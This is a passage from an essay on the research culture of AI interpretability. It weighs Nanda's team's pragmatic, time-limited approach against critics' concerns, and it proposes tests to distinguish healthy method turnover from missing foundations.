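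The platform doesn't have any users yet. It probably wouldn't have settled the permutation dispute, which took new mathematics to resolve, but readers of the first paper could have learned from it that another team disagreed. It would be most useful for small results that now get lost in chat groups and on social media, if enough people contribute.

### What researchers get rewarded for

Lan and colleagues point out that checking other people's work brings little prestige. The pragmatic programme of Nanda's team may discourage such checking further. The team prefers settings that few people have explored, because discoveries come more easily there, and says it is much easier to have a large impact on reasoning models now than on SAEs. It also holds studies of toy models to a higher standard, because their results may not generalise. A researcher who followed this advice would have had little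 reason to join the permutation dispute, and a two-week limit would have ended most attempts to resolve it.

The blogger yogesh worries that measurable tasks displace work on understanding models. A project can teach researchers something about a model without beating a simple baseline, or do the reverse. If both achievements count in principle but only beating the baseline is easy to see, yogesh expects projects that only improve understanding to disappear.

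Nanda's team says the objection that it is giving up breakthroughs for quick wins might be true. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but they agree that some people should do it. They expect that it is already too common, because many researchers enjoy it most. They also describe the two weeks as a point to check progress, when someone can continue if there are good signs or try another approach to the same problem. Some kinds of research need longer.

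This answers part of the objection. Researchers can build on earlier work while returning to the same problem with a new approach, but that is harder if they move to whichever setting is newest. The team also praises a group at Anthropic that follows its curiosity and uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check, which suggests that strict limits aren't always necessary.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

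Both explanations predict that many methods will fail, so the number of failures doesn't help to choose between them. They make different predictions about what happens around each failure.

| | If turnover is healthy exploration | If foundations are missing |
|---|---|---|
| When researchers drop a method | Usually after a comparison or a failed prediction | Often just because a newer method has appeared |
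| What happens to its faults | Later methods correct them | The same faults return in later methods |
| What separate teams find in one model | Similar explanations, or a test that settles the disagreement | Conflicting explanations that all pass the accepted tests |

Researchers could test the last prediction fairly easily by giving several teams the same model and the same behaviour to explain, without letting them see each other's work. It would be best to include some models whose circuits are known in advance, because the teams could agree on a wrong answer.
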